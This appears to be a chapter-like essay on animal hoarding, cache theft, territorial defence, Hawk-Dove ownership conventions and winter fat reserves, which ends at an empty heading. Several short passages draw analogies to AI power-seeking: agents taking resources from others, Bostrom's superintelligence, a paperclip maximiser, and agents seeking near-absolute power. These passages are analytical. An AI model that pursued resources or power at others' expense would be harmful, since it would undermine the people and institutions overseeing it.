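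In *Cache Pilfering Risks Vary With Seed Species and Pilferers*, Cha, Li and colleagues (2025) provide good support for the premise that thieves are also hoarders. They put Edward's long-tailed rats, a scatter-hoarding species, one at a time into walled enclosures with 40 tagged seeds and gave each rat a night to hide them. The next night they replaced the rat with a stranger, either another long-tailed rat or one of four smaller rodents that mainly keep larders. The long-tailed rats stole the most seeds and hid more of the stolen seeds again than the other species did. But the long-tailed rats weighed about 450 to 510 grams and the other rodents only 23 to 68, so appetite may explain some of the difference. The experiment also couldn't show whether owners steal back what they lose, because the owners had been removed.

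Other evidence counts against the idea that animals simply tolerate theft. Zwolak and colleagues note that under reciprocal pilferage, animals should put their effort into stealing well instead of preventing theft. Yet many work hard to prevent it. *Chickadees are selfish group members when it comes to food caching* (2010) reports experiments in which birds watched by a familiar flock-mate moved their caches to surfaces facing away from it, out of its sight. When nobody was watching, they used all the sites equally. *The socioeconomics of food hoarding in wild squirrels* (Robin and Jacobs, 2022) reports that grey squirrels turn their backs on other squirrels while burying food. The squirrels also bury their preferred foods in the open, where there are fewer thieves but predators are more dangerous. An animal that could count on recovering its losses from its neighbours would have little reason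 to take that risk.

Owners may also do better than the daily losses suggest. Daly, Jacobs and colleagues (1992) gave nine kangaroo rats dyed food to cache and looked for the dye in the droppings of animals nearby. Thieves had taken a lot from five of the nine, but even these owners used their own caches at least as much as any single thief did. The 1978 condition depends on this comparison, although nine animals are too few to estimate the owner's advantage reliably.

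### Boom-and-bust seed crops

Many trees whose seeds are scattered by animals produce an enormous crop in some years and very little in others, a pattern called masting. Zwolak and colleagues modeled how masting affects hoarding, using numbers mostly from European beech trees and yellow-necked mice.

Each autumn in the model, a mouse gathers seeds, eats up to some threshold and caches the rest. It uses the seeds it eats in autumn to produce young. In winter and spring, the surviving owners recover what they can from their own caches, and every mouse, including those born too late to have cached anything, steals from the others. In summer the mice live on other food. Zwolak and colleagues looked for the evolutionarily stable threshold. They kept the average seed crop the same and varied only how much it changed from year to year.

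The more the seeds were concentrated in mast years, the more of them the mice cached, for two reasons. First, fewer thieves are around. A mouse with ten times the food can't raise ten times the young, so a glut in one year doesn't make up for several lean ones, and the population is small when the next big crop falls. Second, with so many seeds per mouse, eating one more seed in autumn adds very little to the number of young, so the mouse loses little by burying that seed instead. In the formula, a mast year both raises p and lowers C.

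In the standard case of Zwolak and colleagues' model, an owner is three times as likely as any one thief to find a cache, but most cached seeds disappear in other ways, such as decay. An owner that survives to winter recovers less than 1% of what it hid. Caching evolves anyway, because a mouse that has eaten thousands of beechnuts gains almost nothing from the next one. Zwolak and colleagues deliberately chose a high rate of loss so that caching would not evolve too easily. They also ran the model with owners 1.5 and 6 times as likely as a thief to find a cache. A larger advantage led to more caching, but a small one was sufficient when crops varied enough from year to year.

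Longer gaps between mast years also increased caching. They sometimes raised the number of mice and sometimes lowered it, so theft could rise or fall. But each mouse always had more seeds when the big crop came, so it gave up less by saving each one, and this outweighed any extra theft.

In the model, better survival increases caching only if it comes in autumn. About 36% of mice survive each four-month period, so nearly two thirds of those that cache seeds in autumn die before they can eat them. Better autumn survival means that more owners live to use their stores, so caching increases even though theft does too. Better survival in winter or summer adds mice to the population without helping owners through the autumn. There are then more thieves and fewer seeds per mouse when the next big crop falls, and caching declines.

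There is some field evidence for the drop in theft. Zwolak and colleagues cite an estimate that animals took 54% of the seeds in artificial caches in ordinary years but only 5% in mast years. That could be because there were fewer thieves, or because the thieves had so many seeds available above ground that they didn't bother to dig. The model leaves out any effect of food on survival because, Zwolak and colleagues argue, rodents put extra energy mainly into breeding. They also expect a weaker effect on the crow family, whose numbers probably vary less with the seed crop because the birds live longer and breed more slowly than mice.

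### When the thief is stronger

These models all treat animals as equals, but in a flock of willow tits, high-ranking birds can take food from low-ranking ones and not the other way round. Brodin and colleagues asked how much birds of each rank should store.

The model has one dominant bird and one subordinate, each with its own part of the trees. Both decide in autumn how much to store there. Over a winter of 100 days, the dominant can feed in either part, while the subordinate has to stay in its own and tolerate the dominant's visits. The dominant does best to raid first, while the subordinate's stores are still full, and then return to its own untouched food. Each stored item adds the same small risk of death as in the lone-forager model, and each part of the trees also supplies unstored food equivalent to 10,000 items. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which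 neither bird could do better by changing only its own.

Suppose first that owners have no recovery advantage, so that both birds find the subordinate's caches equally well. The dominant should store nothing, and the subordinate should store 30,000 items, as many as if it lived alone. Theft leaves the subordinate with less food but doesn't change its best hoard size, because the dominant takes the same share of all the food there, whether or not it is stored.

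If the subordinate finds four times as much of its own hidden food as the dominant does, the dominant should store 22,943 items and spend about 79 days at home, and the subordinate should store 31,615 items. The table compares the two cases. The amounts eaten and the fitness scores come from putting the model's standard values into its equations.

| | No advantage: dominant | No advantage: subordinate | 4 to 1 advantage: dominant | 4 to 1 advantage: subordinate |
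|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items stored | 0 | 30,000 | 22,943 | 31,615 |
| Days the dominant spends raiding | 80 | – | 21 | – |
| Items eaten over the winter | 17,800 | 17,400 | 21,900 | 25,300 |
| Chance of surviving the costs of storing | 100% | 47% | 56% | 45% |
| Fitness (items eaten × survival) | 17,800 | 8,200 | 12,300 | 11,500 |

If the subordinate bird is no better than the dominant at finding the food it stored, the two eat almost the same amount, but the subordinate takes all the risk of storing the food, and the dominant ends up with more than twice the fitness. A good memory for its own caches brings the subordinate nearly level with the dominant and forces the dominant to work for its food.

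Being stronger therefore makes a bird hoard less here and take more from others. Someone who measured only how much each bird stores would wrongly conclude that the dominant one is less acquisitive. The same mistake is possible with AI agents. An agent that builds up no reserves may have no use for more resources, or it may be strong enough to rely on taking them from others when it needs them.

Hard winters change the dominant's behaviour in opposite ways, depending on whether it could predict them. If winters are predictably harsh, there is less food in the trees, and the dominant should store almost as much as the subordinate. If a winter turns out worse than the birds had prepared for, it's too late to store more, and the dominant should spend more of its time raiding. If winters are predictably mild, with more than about 18,250 items available without storing, the dominant should again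 store nothing, even with owners keeping their 4 to 1 advantage.

Brodin and colleagues knew of no species in which high-ranking animals store no food, and they took this as a sign that real hoarders have an advantage in recovering their own caches. Their model favors the dominant animal by assuming it never has to fight for what it takes. The subordinate's indifference to theft also depends on assuming that fitness rises in proportion to food.

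Brodin and Lundborg (2003), in *Rank-dependent hoarding effort in willow tits (Parus montanus)*, tested three of the predictions on wild birds. They found that willow tits hoarded more as conditions got worse, that subordinates stored at a higher rate than dominants, and that dominants increased their hoarding proportionally more than subordinates did as conditions worsened. The third result is the most useful, because a simpler explanation could account for the second. Subordinates have less reliable access to food in winter, so they might need larger reserves even if nobody stole from them. Their fat reserves, which can't be stolen, are also larger than those of dominants.

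Earlier observations of willow tits also suggest that rank affects hoarding in more than one way. Brodin and colleagues cite a study in which subordinates stored more than dominants while foraging naturally, and another in which dominants stored more at feeders available only briefly. Perhaps a dominant bird stores less when it can rely on robbing others later, but more when its rank gives it first access to a temporary surplus.

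### Guard it or scatter it

An animal that can keep thieves away can store all its food in one larder and guard it, so it doesn't need to be better than thieves at finding hidden food. From their comparison of mammals, Mahoney and Pasch inferred that the earliest food-storing mammals kept larders and that scatter-hoarding evolved from larder-hoarding.

Crowded species tend to keep larders, which makes sense if neighbours steal. Scattered caches are safest when few animals are searching for them, as in Zwolak and colleagues' mast years, but when many animals live nearby, an owner may need to guard its food. Among ground squirrels and chipmunks, scatter-hoarders tend to live at lower densities, as this account predicts, but among tree squirrels, scatter-hoarding is associated with warmer climates instead. Mahoney and Pasch also found that scatter-hoarders tend to have larger brains, which fits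 a strategy that depends on remembering many places.

Robin and Jacobs call scatter-hoarding "the best of a bad job" for squirrels that must store food for winter but can't defend a larder. Whether a squirrel can defend one depends partly on the food. Spruce cones in a red squirrel's cold, damp heap can't germinate, so the heap is worth guarding for years. Acorns and hickory nuts sprout within months, and the trees bear them too unpredictably for a squirrel to benefit from defending a patch of forest.

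Some animals switch between scattering their food and keeping it in a larder. Yellow-pine chipmunks scatter seeds during the summer, when they range widely, and as winter approaches they move them into the burrow where they will hibernate. Captive Siberian chipmunks that lost a lot of food from their larders began to scatter food instead. So theft can push an animal away from a larder as well as towards one, depending on whether it can keep thieves out.

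Scattering also guards against losing everything at once. Suppose a thief has a 10% chance of emptying a larder of 100 seeds, or a 10% chance of finding each of 100 single-seed caches. The owner keeps 90 seeds on average either way. But it has a 10% chance of starting the winter with nothing if it uses the larder, and practically no chance if it scatters the seeds. Daly and colleagues suggested this explanation for why their kangaroo rats soon began to move food away from home and scatter it, even though limited evidence suggested that food was safer from thieves near home.

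An animal that can defend its larder may lose almost nothing to theft. Donald and Boutin (2011), in *Intraspecific cache pilferage by larder-hoarding red squirrels (Tamiasciurus hudsonicus)*, marked spruce cones in the Yukon and checked which squirrels ended up with them. Only 14% of the squirrels stole any, and stolen cones made up 0.3% of those in larders. Red squirrels elsewhere steal more. When Donald and Boutin removed owners from their territories, the squirrels most likely to raid the unguarded cones were younger ones with small stores of their own. This differs from willow tits, among which stronger birds steal from weaker ones.

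## When is a territory worth defending?

The red squirrels that lose almost no cones to thieves guard their larders and also keep other squirrels out of the surrounding forest, which gives them control of food they haven't collected yet. A territory is an area that an animal or group keeps more or less to itself through attacks or threats. Defending a territory is more like the power-seeking that worries writers on AI than storing food is, because the owner gains by shutting others out. Yet many animals that could use more food don't try to control the place where they find it.

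### Economic defendability

Biologists long argued about what territories are for. Jerram Brown thought the question too general to have a single answer, so in *The Evolution of Diversity in Avian Territorial Systems* (1964) he asked which conditions favour aggression, and named two. Animals must be competing for something in short supply, and it must be economically defendable, meaning that an animal gains more from exclusive use of it than it loses by guarding it. Guarding takes time and energy, keeps the animal from other opportunities and risks injury.

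Brandt's cormorants nest on islands and cliffs along the Pacific coast of North America and catch all their food at sea. A male defends his nest and a few feet of bare ground around it. No cormorant can keep the others out of the sea, however fiercely they compete for fish, so selection can't favour defending a feeding territory.

Sage grouse eat on land, where a male could guard a patch of food. Brown argued that this would waste effort in the breeding season, because there is enough food for all of them and a conspicuous male near the nest would attract predators to the chicks. The males instead fight over small plots on a communal display ground, sometimes until their feathers are bloody. Dominant males got 74% of the 174 observed matings. The same birds are placid when feeding, so how hard an animal fights for one resource is a poor guide to how hard it will fight for another.

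### Why there are two thresholds

A patch of food can be too poor to defend, but it can also be too rich. Suppose a patch of flowers produces P kilocalories of nectar a day. A bird that shares the patch gets a fraction a of the nectar, and a bird that defends it gets a larger fraction, d. The bird uses E kilocalories a day, plus T more if it defends the patch. It can live there

by sharing, if aP ≥ E

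by defending, if dP ≥ E + T

If the bird only needs to balance its budget, defence is worthwhile when the patch can support a defender but can't support a bird that shares:

(E + T)/d ≤ P < E/a

If E is 13, T 0.75, a 0.64 and d 0.92, close to the values for the sunbirds described below, the lower threshold is 14.9 kilocalories and the upper one 20.3. Below 14.9, the patch can't feed its owner even with most competitors gone. The bird wastes energy by chasing competitors when the patch has more than 20.3, because it can eat all it needs alongside them. If a bird that shared its patch got 90% of the nectar, the upper threshold would fall to 14.4, below the lower one, and no patch would be worth defending.

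This upper threshold exists because the bird has a satiable goal. A bird that benefits from every extra kilocalorie should defend whenever (d − a)P is greater than T, however rich the patch. A richer patch would make it stop defending only by attracting too many intruders. On a patch producing 40 kilocalories, keeping intruders out gains the bird 11.2 kilocalories, so it should give up once chasing them uses more than that. Bostrom's superintelligence would have a tiny T because it has no serious rivals, so its restraint would again depend on having a satiable goal.

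### The sunbird's energy budget

Frank Gill and Larry Wolf published the most famous test of Brown's idea in 1975. They studied the golden-winged sunbird, a nectar-feeding bird of the Kenyan highlands that weighs about 15 grams. In *Revisiting Gill and Wolf 1975* (Sridhar 2020), Gill called Brown's papers "seminal" when asked how the project began. Sunbirds suit the test because they can starve if they go a day without feeding, so a bad decision about defence can soon harm them.

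College of the Holy Cross' *Modeling Resource Competition*, a set of teaching notes, calculates how long a sunbird must feed each day. The bird uses about 0.4 kilocalories an hour sitting, 1.0 feeding and 3.0 chasing rivals. It needs about 13 kilocalories for a full day and night, including 5.6 while asleep. It spends about 1.5 seconds at each flower, and a microlitre of nectar provides 0.0007 kilocalories. If the average flower holds V microlitres, the bird therefore has to feed for 7.74/V hours a day.

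Undefended flowers hold less nectar because many birds drink from them. A bird with its own territory can feed for less time, and it saves 0.6 kilocalories for each hour it sits instead of feeding. But an hour of chasing uses 2.6 kilocalories more than an hour of sitting. The table shows how long a bird could spend on defence before using up the energy it saves.

| Nectar per flower, undefended → defended (microlitres) | Feeding time, undefended (hours) | Feeding time, defended (hours) | Energy saved (kilocalories) | Break-even defence time (minutes) |
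|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 7.74 | 3.87 | 2.32 | 54 |
| 2 → 3 | 3.87 | 2.58 | 0.77 | 18 |
| 3 → 4 | 2.58 | 1.94 | 0.39 | 9 |
| 4 → 6 | 1.94 | 1.29 | 0.39 | 9 |

Gill and Wolf found that a sunbird spent about 17 minutes a day defending a typical territory. This defence is just worthwhile if it raises the nectar from 2 to 3 microlitres per flower. The bird loses energy if defence raises the nectar from 4 to 6 microlitres, even though the proportional increase is the same.

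In general, the break-even time in minutes is about 107 × (1/U − 1/D), where U and D are the microlitres of nectar in an undefended and a defended flower. However much nectar the defended flowers hold, this cannot exceed 107/U. A bird that needs 17 minutes a day to keep intruders out should therefore stop defending once undefended flowers hold about 6.3 microlitres. At that level it can feed itself in about an hour and a quarter, so it has little feeding time left to save.

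The closeness of 17 minutes to the predicted limit of 18 is only weak support for the model, though the College of the Holy Cross notes treat it as support. Gill and Wolf based their estimates of hourly energy use partly on other species, and small changes in those estimates affect the result. Counting the full 3.0 kilocalories for each hour of chasing, without subtracting what the bird would have used sitting, lowers the limit to about 16 minutes, so birds that defended for 17 would lose a little energy. Even with a limit of 18 minutes, they would gain only 0.04 kilocalories a day, or 0.3% of their energy budget. A better test is whether sunbirds start and stop defending when the model predicts they should.

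### When sunbirds stop defending

Gill and Wolf (1979), in *Nectar Loss by Golden-Winged Sunbirds to Competitors*, measured how much nectar sunbirds save by defending flowers. They marked up to 100 flower heads in plots of 50 square metres and recorded every visit for four hours at a time. They knew roughly how fast the flowers refilled and how much each species of sunbird removed, so they could estimate how much nectar each bird lost to earlier visitors.

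Males with territories lost 8% of the nectar they could have had, and males without territories lost at least 36%. To make up for these losses, the territorial males had to feed for 17% longer each day and the others for 72% longer. Some of the difference may be due to the years, because most of the data on territorial males came from 1973, a dry year with few flowers, and most of the data on the others came from 1975, which was wetter. Without competitors, the territorial males' flowers would have given them 3.9 microlitres per visit, compared with 4.4 for the others, so better flowers don't explain their smaller losses.

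In 1975, males that didn't defend a territory got 2.7 microlitres per flower. According to the earlier model, a territory would have had to provide 4.0 microlitres to justify spending 2% of the day on defence, and 5.5 to justify 3%. Gill and Wolf concluded that defence wasn't worthwhile that year, and most of the birds didn't defend. But a bird that needed to spend only 2% of its day on defence would have broken even if it lost only 8% of the 4.4 microlitres available, which would have left it with 4.0.

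On some days, undefended flowers provided as little as 1 to 1.5 microlitres, and Gill and Wolf saw some birds defending territories, as the model predicts. There were also signs of a lower threshold, since owners got the smallest amounts from their own flowers, under 2 microlitres, just before abandoning their territories. Low nectar can therefore favour either defending a territory or abandoning it. A bird can gain a lot by chasing away competitors that are draining the flowers, but not if the flowers are producing little nectar.

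Defence also works only against birds that leave when challenged. One morning a bronzy sunbird, a larger species that dominates the golden-winged sunbird, fed without interference in a male golden-winged's territory and took 4.5% of the nectar he could have had that morning.

The sunbirds made these decisions in a fairly new environment. The plant they fed on, a tall orange-flowered mint, had become abundant over the previous 50 to 100 years as maize farming spread. Selection had little time to adapt the birds to those fields, so they were probably following a more general rule that responds to how much nectar they get and how many rivals they meet, much as a built-in drive to hoard can respond to day length.

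### Changing the size of a territory, or sharing it

Carpenter and MacMillen (1975), in *Threshold model of feeding territoriality*, tested a similar model on Hawaiian honeycreepers, another group of nectar-feeding birds. They measured how much energy the flowers produced in 24 hours and compared it with the energy budgets of birds with and without territories. The results fitted the model. Whether the birds set up territories depended more on the amount of nectar than on the number of intruders or how the flowers were spread out.

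A comparison like this can't fully separate the effects of food and intruders, because good flowers attract more birds. Experimenters can instead change the food directly. Stanford University's *Optimally Foraging Hummers* describes how Carpenter, Paton and Hixon did this with rufous hummingbirds, which defend patches of flowers at stops on a 2,000-mile migration. When the researchers covered half the flowers in a territory with cloth, the owner enlarged the territory. They also replaced the bird's usual perch with one attached to a scale, to weigh the bird whenever it landed. Over several days, the birds adjusted the size of their territories by trial and error until they were gaining as much weight per day as they could.

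These hummingbirds were trying to fatten up for the next flight, so for a few days more energy was nearly always better. Even so, they didn't keep expanding their territories, because a larger territory takes more energy to patrol and defend. The result also shows that an animal can reach a good level of acquisition without working it out in advance. It can try a size, see how much weight it gains, and adjust, which is closer to learning from reward than to planning.

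An owner can also adjust by letting another animal share its territory. Nick Davies and Alasdair Houston studied pied wagtails in winter along a river near Oxford, where each owner walked a regular circuit of the bank, eating insects that the water had washed up. The food built up again between visits, so an intruder that had just walked a stretch left little food there. Yet on some days the owner let a second bird, called a "satellite", stay.

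The satellite ate some of the food, but it also helped chase away other wagtails. On days with plenty of insects, many intruders came, and the owner gained more from this help than it lost by sharing. When food was scarce, the owner drove the satellite out. An owner's tolerance can therefore depend on both the other bird's help and the food supply.

### How well does food predict territoriality?

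Economic defendability predicts that animals will defend food that is dense, clumped in a small area and likely to be there tomorrow. This fits the cormorants, which don't defend fishing areas because fish move around, and the sunbirds, which defend flowers that keep producing nectar in the same place for weeks.

Clumped food is easier to defend because one owner can watch all of it. In *A Test of the Adaptiveness of Interspecific Territoriality in the Blue-Throated Hummingbird*, Lyon, Crandall and McKone put ten feeders close together, and a male drove out every other hummingbird except females of his own species. A predictable supply is not enough to make defense worthwhile. After the sunbird work, Gill went to Costa Rica to study long-billed hermits, hummingbirds that follow a regular route between flowers and defend none of them. Their nectar is also renewable, but the flowers are too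 far apart for one bird to guard them all.

It is harder to tell whether animals respond to the food itself or to the competitors it attracts. Eberhard and Ewald (1994) describe the evidence as seemingly inconsistent. Rufous hummingbirds enlarged their territories when experimenters reduced the number of flowers, and many field studies of nectar-feeding birds have found smaller territories where there is more food. But in two species of reef fish, territories shrank when experimenters added competitors and didn't change when experimenters altered the food supply.

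In the hummingbird experiment, nobody measured how many intruders came. Fewer flowers may have attracted fewer rivals, which would have made a larger territory easier to hold. The time the birds spent on defence didn't change. This fits that explanation, since having fewer intruders might roughly offset having a larger area to defend, but it doesn't prove it.

Some territories have little to do with food. Male calliope hummingbirds hold territories during the breeding season even though they could feed faster on undefended flowers nearby, and in June they leave their territories for nearly all their meals. In Colorado in 1986, hummingbirds were rare and nectar was abundant, yet their territories were larger than usual. Stanford University's *Optimally Foraging Hummers* suggests that the males were trying to improve their chances of finding a mate. A large area may also have been easier to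 defend with so few rivals. A measure based only on food would have been wrong in both cases.

Brown suggested another reason for an animal to hold more land than it needs for food. In many songbirds, only the owner of a territory can breed, so an aggressive bird that shuts others out may leave more descendants than they do, even if there is enough food for everyone. Selection will then favour aggression, as long as it doesn't reduce the bird's own survival or breeding too much. Brown thought this happened among some warblers during outbreaks of spruce budworm, a caterpillar they eat, when both food and birds were plentiful.

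This argument works because natural selection favors animals that leave more offspring than others. An AI agent with a goal such as calculating pi would gain nothing merely by making another agent do worse. An agent trained to win a competition might, so the evidence from songbirds would be more relevant to it.

Evidence from humans is also mixed. According to Parker, Parker and Codding (2019), models of economic defendability are powerful but don't explain all the variation in human territoriality. They add profitability, the amount of food people get per hour of work. People who rely on food that is abundant but yields little per hour should spend more time gathering and less time travelling. Staying in one place probably makes it easier to defend, so the effect of abundance on territoriality could depend on how much work the food takes.

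Territories also limit how many animals can live in an area, and the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed that they evolved to keep populations from growing too large. Brown objected that a gene doesn't become more common if its benefits go equally to animals with and without it. Any effect on the population is more likely to be a by-product of competition between individuals than the reason animals stay out of their neighbours' territories. López-Sepulcre and Kokko (2005) took this approach in *Territorial Defense, Territory Size, and Population Regulation*, modelling how the effort animals put into defence evolves and how many animals the environment can then hold.

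### Why intruders often back down

Intruders sometimes fight owners for good territories, but animals settle many of these disputes without injury. In the 1970s, the biologist John Maynard Smith and his colleagues used the Hawk-Dove game to explain how this restraint could benefit each animal individually.

In the game, two animals of the same species meet over a resource worth V. An animal that plays Hawk fights until it wins or is injured, and an injury lowers its payoff by C. An animal that plays Dove only displays, and retreats if the other attacks. Two Hawks each have an even chance of winning, so each gets (V − C)/2 on average. A Hawk that meets a Dove gets V, and the Dove gets nothing. Two Doves get V/2 each on average.

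Let V be 4 and C be 10. A population of Doves isn't stable, because a rare Hawk gets 4 from each meeting while Doves average 2 when they meet each other. A population of Hawks isn't stable either, because two Hawks lose an average of 3 each while a Dove that retreats from them loses nothing. With only these two strategies, the population settles at 40% Hawks and 60% Doves. Both then get an average of 1.2 per meeting, less than the 2 they would get if they all played Dove, and 16% of meetings end in an injury.

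A third strategy is to play Hawk as the owner and Dove as the intruder. If each animal is the owner in half its meetings, the average payoffs are as follows.

| Strategy | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove | Against an animal that respects ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −3 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Respects ownership | −1.5 | 3 | 2 |

When every animal respects ownership, each gets an average of 2 and none gets hurt. A rare Hawk would get only 0.5, because it has to fight every owner it challenges, and a rare Dove would get 1, because it doesn't fight for what it already has. Respect for ownership is therefore an evolutionarily stable strategy. It can also spread when it is rare, because an animal that respects ownership gets 1.2 in the mixture of Hawks and Doves, the same as the others, but gets more than they do against an opponent that also respects ownership.

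An intruder retreats because the owner is likely to fight, and the owner fights because the intruder is likely to retreat, so the rule holds without a sense of fairness or anyone to enforce it. But the opposite rule, under which the owner always gives way, would be just as stable in this simple game. The game therefore shows that a convention can prevent fights, but not why it should favour owners. In real animals, the owner may be stronger, since it had to win the territory. It may also have more to lose, because it already knows where the food is.

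Many animals also find out how strong their opponent is before they fight. Male red deer roar at each other, then walk side by side, and only then lock antlers and push. According to the College of the Holy Cross notes, serious fights happen when the two misjudge each other or are evenly matched, though evenly matched animals often don't fight if one already holds the territory. This suggests that ownership has some effect beyond strength.

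Respect for ownership stops being stable once the value of the resource (V) exceeds the harm from an injury (C). If V rises to 12 and C stays at 10, animals that respect ownership average 6 in contests with each other, but a Hawk among them averages 6.5, so Hawks take over. Something like this may explain the behaviour of some aphids that live on poplar leaves. Females kick each other for the position at the base of the leaf, where a mother has the most offspring, and some die in these fights. The position probably improves a female's lifetime success enough to be worth the risk of being killed.

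The same comparison would apply to AI agents that could take resources from one another or from people. A convention of respecting ownership would restrain them only if they stood to lose more from a failed attempt than the resource was worth. It would be least reliable in the case Tarsney singles out, where an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

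## Why do animals not carry as much fat as they can?

Small birds stop fattening well before they reach the most they could carry, even though fat has some advantages over a hoard or a territory. Rivals can't steal it, it doesn't rot, and the animal never has to remember where it is. A small bird in winter also needs fat every night, because the food in its gut won't last until morning.

A shortage of food doesn't explain why animals carry less fat than they can. Vinken points out that birds at higher latitudes carry more fat than birds farther south, even where they have no more food. He also notes that birds are heaviest in midwinter, when food is hardest to find. If they put on all the fat their food allowed, they would be heaviest when food was plentiful. *Beyond Circannual Fattening* reports the same winter peak in snowfinches, which live high in the mountains.

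Birds with average fat reserves are probably safer than the fattest birds. Ornithologists once disagreed about this, but most later work supports it. Lehikoinen named this view "averagely fat is fit" and the opposing view "fat is fit".

### What fat costs

*Predation Risk and Unpredictable Feeding Conditions* (Lima, 1986) treats a bird's winter weight as a trade-off between the risk of starving and the risk of being eaten. If starvation were the only danger, the bird should be as heavy as possible. But it has to forage to gain fat, which exposes it to predators, and the extra weight may make it easier to catch.

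The evidence that extra weight makes it harder to escape predators is mixed. *A dynamic model of short-term energy management* (Pravosudov and Lucas, 2001) cites some experiments in which heavier birds flew more slowly and took off at a shallower angle, and others that found no substantial effect. Willow tits, for instance, take off just as well with the small amount of fat they gain in a day, though a much larger load could still slow them down.

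Fat also takes energy to carry. In Pravosudov and Lucas's model, a bird's metabolic rate rises with its mass to the power of 0.66, so a 12-gram bird burns about 31% more energy than an 8-gram bird doing the same thing, and has to forage for longer. The energy needed to carry fat also depends on how an animal lives. The University of Bristol's *Why bats, rats and cats store different amounts of fat* explains that bats need a lot of energy to carry extra weight because they fly, whereas carnivores spend much of their time resting and so use less energy than busy rodents.

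### Working backwards from dawn

Biologists usually calculate the best level of fat using stochastic dynamic programming, a method for choosing a sequence of actions when chance affects the result of each one. Whether a bird should forage at midday depends on what it could still do in the afternoon, so the calculation starts at the end and works backwards.

Suppose a bird can hold up to three units of fat. In each of two periods, midday and afternoon, it either rests in a safe place or forages. Foraging brings in one unit of fat with probability f, and a predator kills the bird with probability k. The night uses up one unit. The next morning the bird has to find food, and each unit it has left gives it one more attempt. A bird that goes to roost with r units therefore gets r attempts, and its chance of surviving is

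V(r, dusk) = 1 − (1 − f)^r

With f at 0.8, this is 0 for a bird with no fat, 80% with one unit, 96% with two and 99.2% with three. For each earlier period, V(r, t) is the larger of two values:

resting: V(r, t + 1)

foraging: (1 − k)[f V(r + 1, t + 1) + (1 − f) V(r, t + 1)]

The table shows the results for k = 0.05, which makes the afternoon far more dangerous than a real one. The example ignores the energy the bird uses during the day and the predators it meets the next morning.

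| Units of fat | Afternoon: rest | Afternoon: forage | Midday: rest | Midday: forage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | **60.8%** | 60.8% | **78.6%** |
| 1 | 80.0% | **88.2%** | 88.2% | **89.7%** |
| 2 | **96.0%** | 93.6% | **96.0%** | 93.6% |
| 3 | **99.2%** | 94.2% | **99.2%** | 94.2% |

A bird with two units of fat in the afternoon has a 96% chance of surviving if it rests. If it forages, it has a 95% chance of escaping predators. If it escapes, it has an 80% chance of reaching three units and a 20% chance of staying at two, which gives it an average survival chance of 98.6%. Its overall chance of surviving if it forages is therefore 93.6%, lower than if it rests. The survival chances from the best afternoon choices are then used to work out the best choices at midday. In both periods, the bird should forage until it has two units and then stop, although it could hold three.

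McNamara and Houston show that this kind of rule applies generally. If switching between activities adds no danger, an animal trying to stay alive should have a single threshold of reserves. It should choose the dangerous activity that yields more food when its reserves are below the threshold, and the safe one when they are above it. The threshold depends on the environment, as the next table shows for the same bird.

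| Chance of finding food (f) | Chance of being killed per trip (k) | Units at which the bird stops | Survival, starting the afternoon with one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 2 | 88% |
| 80% | 2% | 3 | 91% |
| 80% | 15% | 1 | 80% |
| 95% | 5% | 1 | 95% |
| 50% | 5% | 3 | 59% |

The safest bird in the table is one of the leanest. The two birds that should get fattest, one with few predators and one with unreliable food, have very different chances of survival. So we can't tell much about how well an animal is doing from its reserves alone.

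In this example, the best reserve is below the maximum only because foraging is dangerous and each extra unit adds less safety than the one before. Fat doesn't make the bird slower or hungrier. If foraging were safe, the bird should fill up completely, since a third unit still raises its survival from 96% to 99.2%. Similarly, Bostrom's agent with a goal of 32 paperclips keeps gathering resources to check that it has made them, because checking sacrifices nothing it cares about. Even a small risk or sacrifice per check would eventually stop it.

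Pravosudov and Lucas used the same method on a more realistic scale. Their model bird weighs 8 grams without fat and can carry up to 4 grams of fat, which the model divides into 100 steps. The bird makes a new decision every 20 minutes of a seven-hour winter day. In each 20-minute period, a predator has about a 1 in 19,000 chance of killing an active bird that weighs 8 grams, and a 1 in 8,700 chance of killing one that weighs 12. Pravosudov and Lucas worked backwards through 65 days to find the best decisions, then simulated birds that followed them. A bird that gained nothing from storing food did best when it went to roost with about 2.3 of the 4 grams of fat it could carry.

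### Great tits and sparrowhawks

If predators limit fat, prey should get heavier when predators disappear. Pesticides severely reduced Britain's sparrowhawks in the 1960s, and the hawks recovered after the government restricted them. In *Predation risk and the cost of being fat*, Gosler, Greenwood and Perrins found that since 1950, British great tits had been heavier when there were fewer sparrowhawks, their main predator. Individual tits had adjusted their weight, so the pattern was not caused by hawks killing the heavier ones.

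*Long‐term declines in winter body mass of tits throughout Britain and Ireland* (Furness and Robinson, 2018) reports that the tits' weight dropped in particular regions when the hawks recovered there. This is good evidence that predators affected the tits' weight, because a nationwide change such as warming would be unlikely to match the timing of the hawks' recovery in each region. *Winter body mass and over-ocean flocking as components of danger management* describes similar falls in the midwinter fat of shorebirds, which other researchers have linked to the recovery of birds of prey after the ban on the pesticide DDT.

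Furness and Robinson's own results make predators look less important. They analysed more than 900,000 captures of great, blue and coal tits between 1965 and 2017. Over that period, the winter weights of all three species fell, with adult great tits losing about a gram, or 5% of their weight. Yet the number of sparrowhawks levelled off in the 1990s. In a statistical model of midwinter weights, tits were lighter in warmer winters and when there were more hawks, but for an average winter around 2000 the effect of temperature was more than 20 times as large as that of hawks. Neither factor explained a further year-to-year decline in weight. Furness and Robinson suggest that garden feeders have made food more reliable, so the birds need less fat.

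Some of the lost weight may not be fat. The birds' wings also became shorter, which suggests that the birds got smaller. In *Not-so-great tits*, López-Idiáquez, Cole and colleagues attribute a long-term fall in adult weight in one wild population to conditions early in life. The time of day when birds are weighed also affects the estimates, because birds gain weight until evening. When Furness and Robinson adjusted for the time of day that ringers had caught young blue tits in January, the estimated decline shrank by a quarter.

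*Diurnal mass gain strategies and perceived predation risk* reports an experiment that avoids most of these problems. The researchers used an automatic system to identify and weigh individual great tits in the wild, and showed them models of sparrowhawks. The tits put off gaining weight until later in the day. They still had to fatten for the night, but they spent fewer hours heavy. The researchers concluded that the danger of flying with extra weight explained the results better than the danger of spending time exposed, so extra weight probably does make escape harder, despite the mixed results of the flight tests.

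### Fat as insurance

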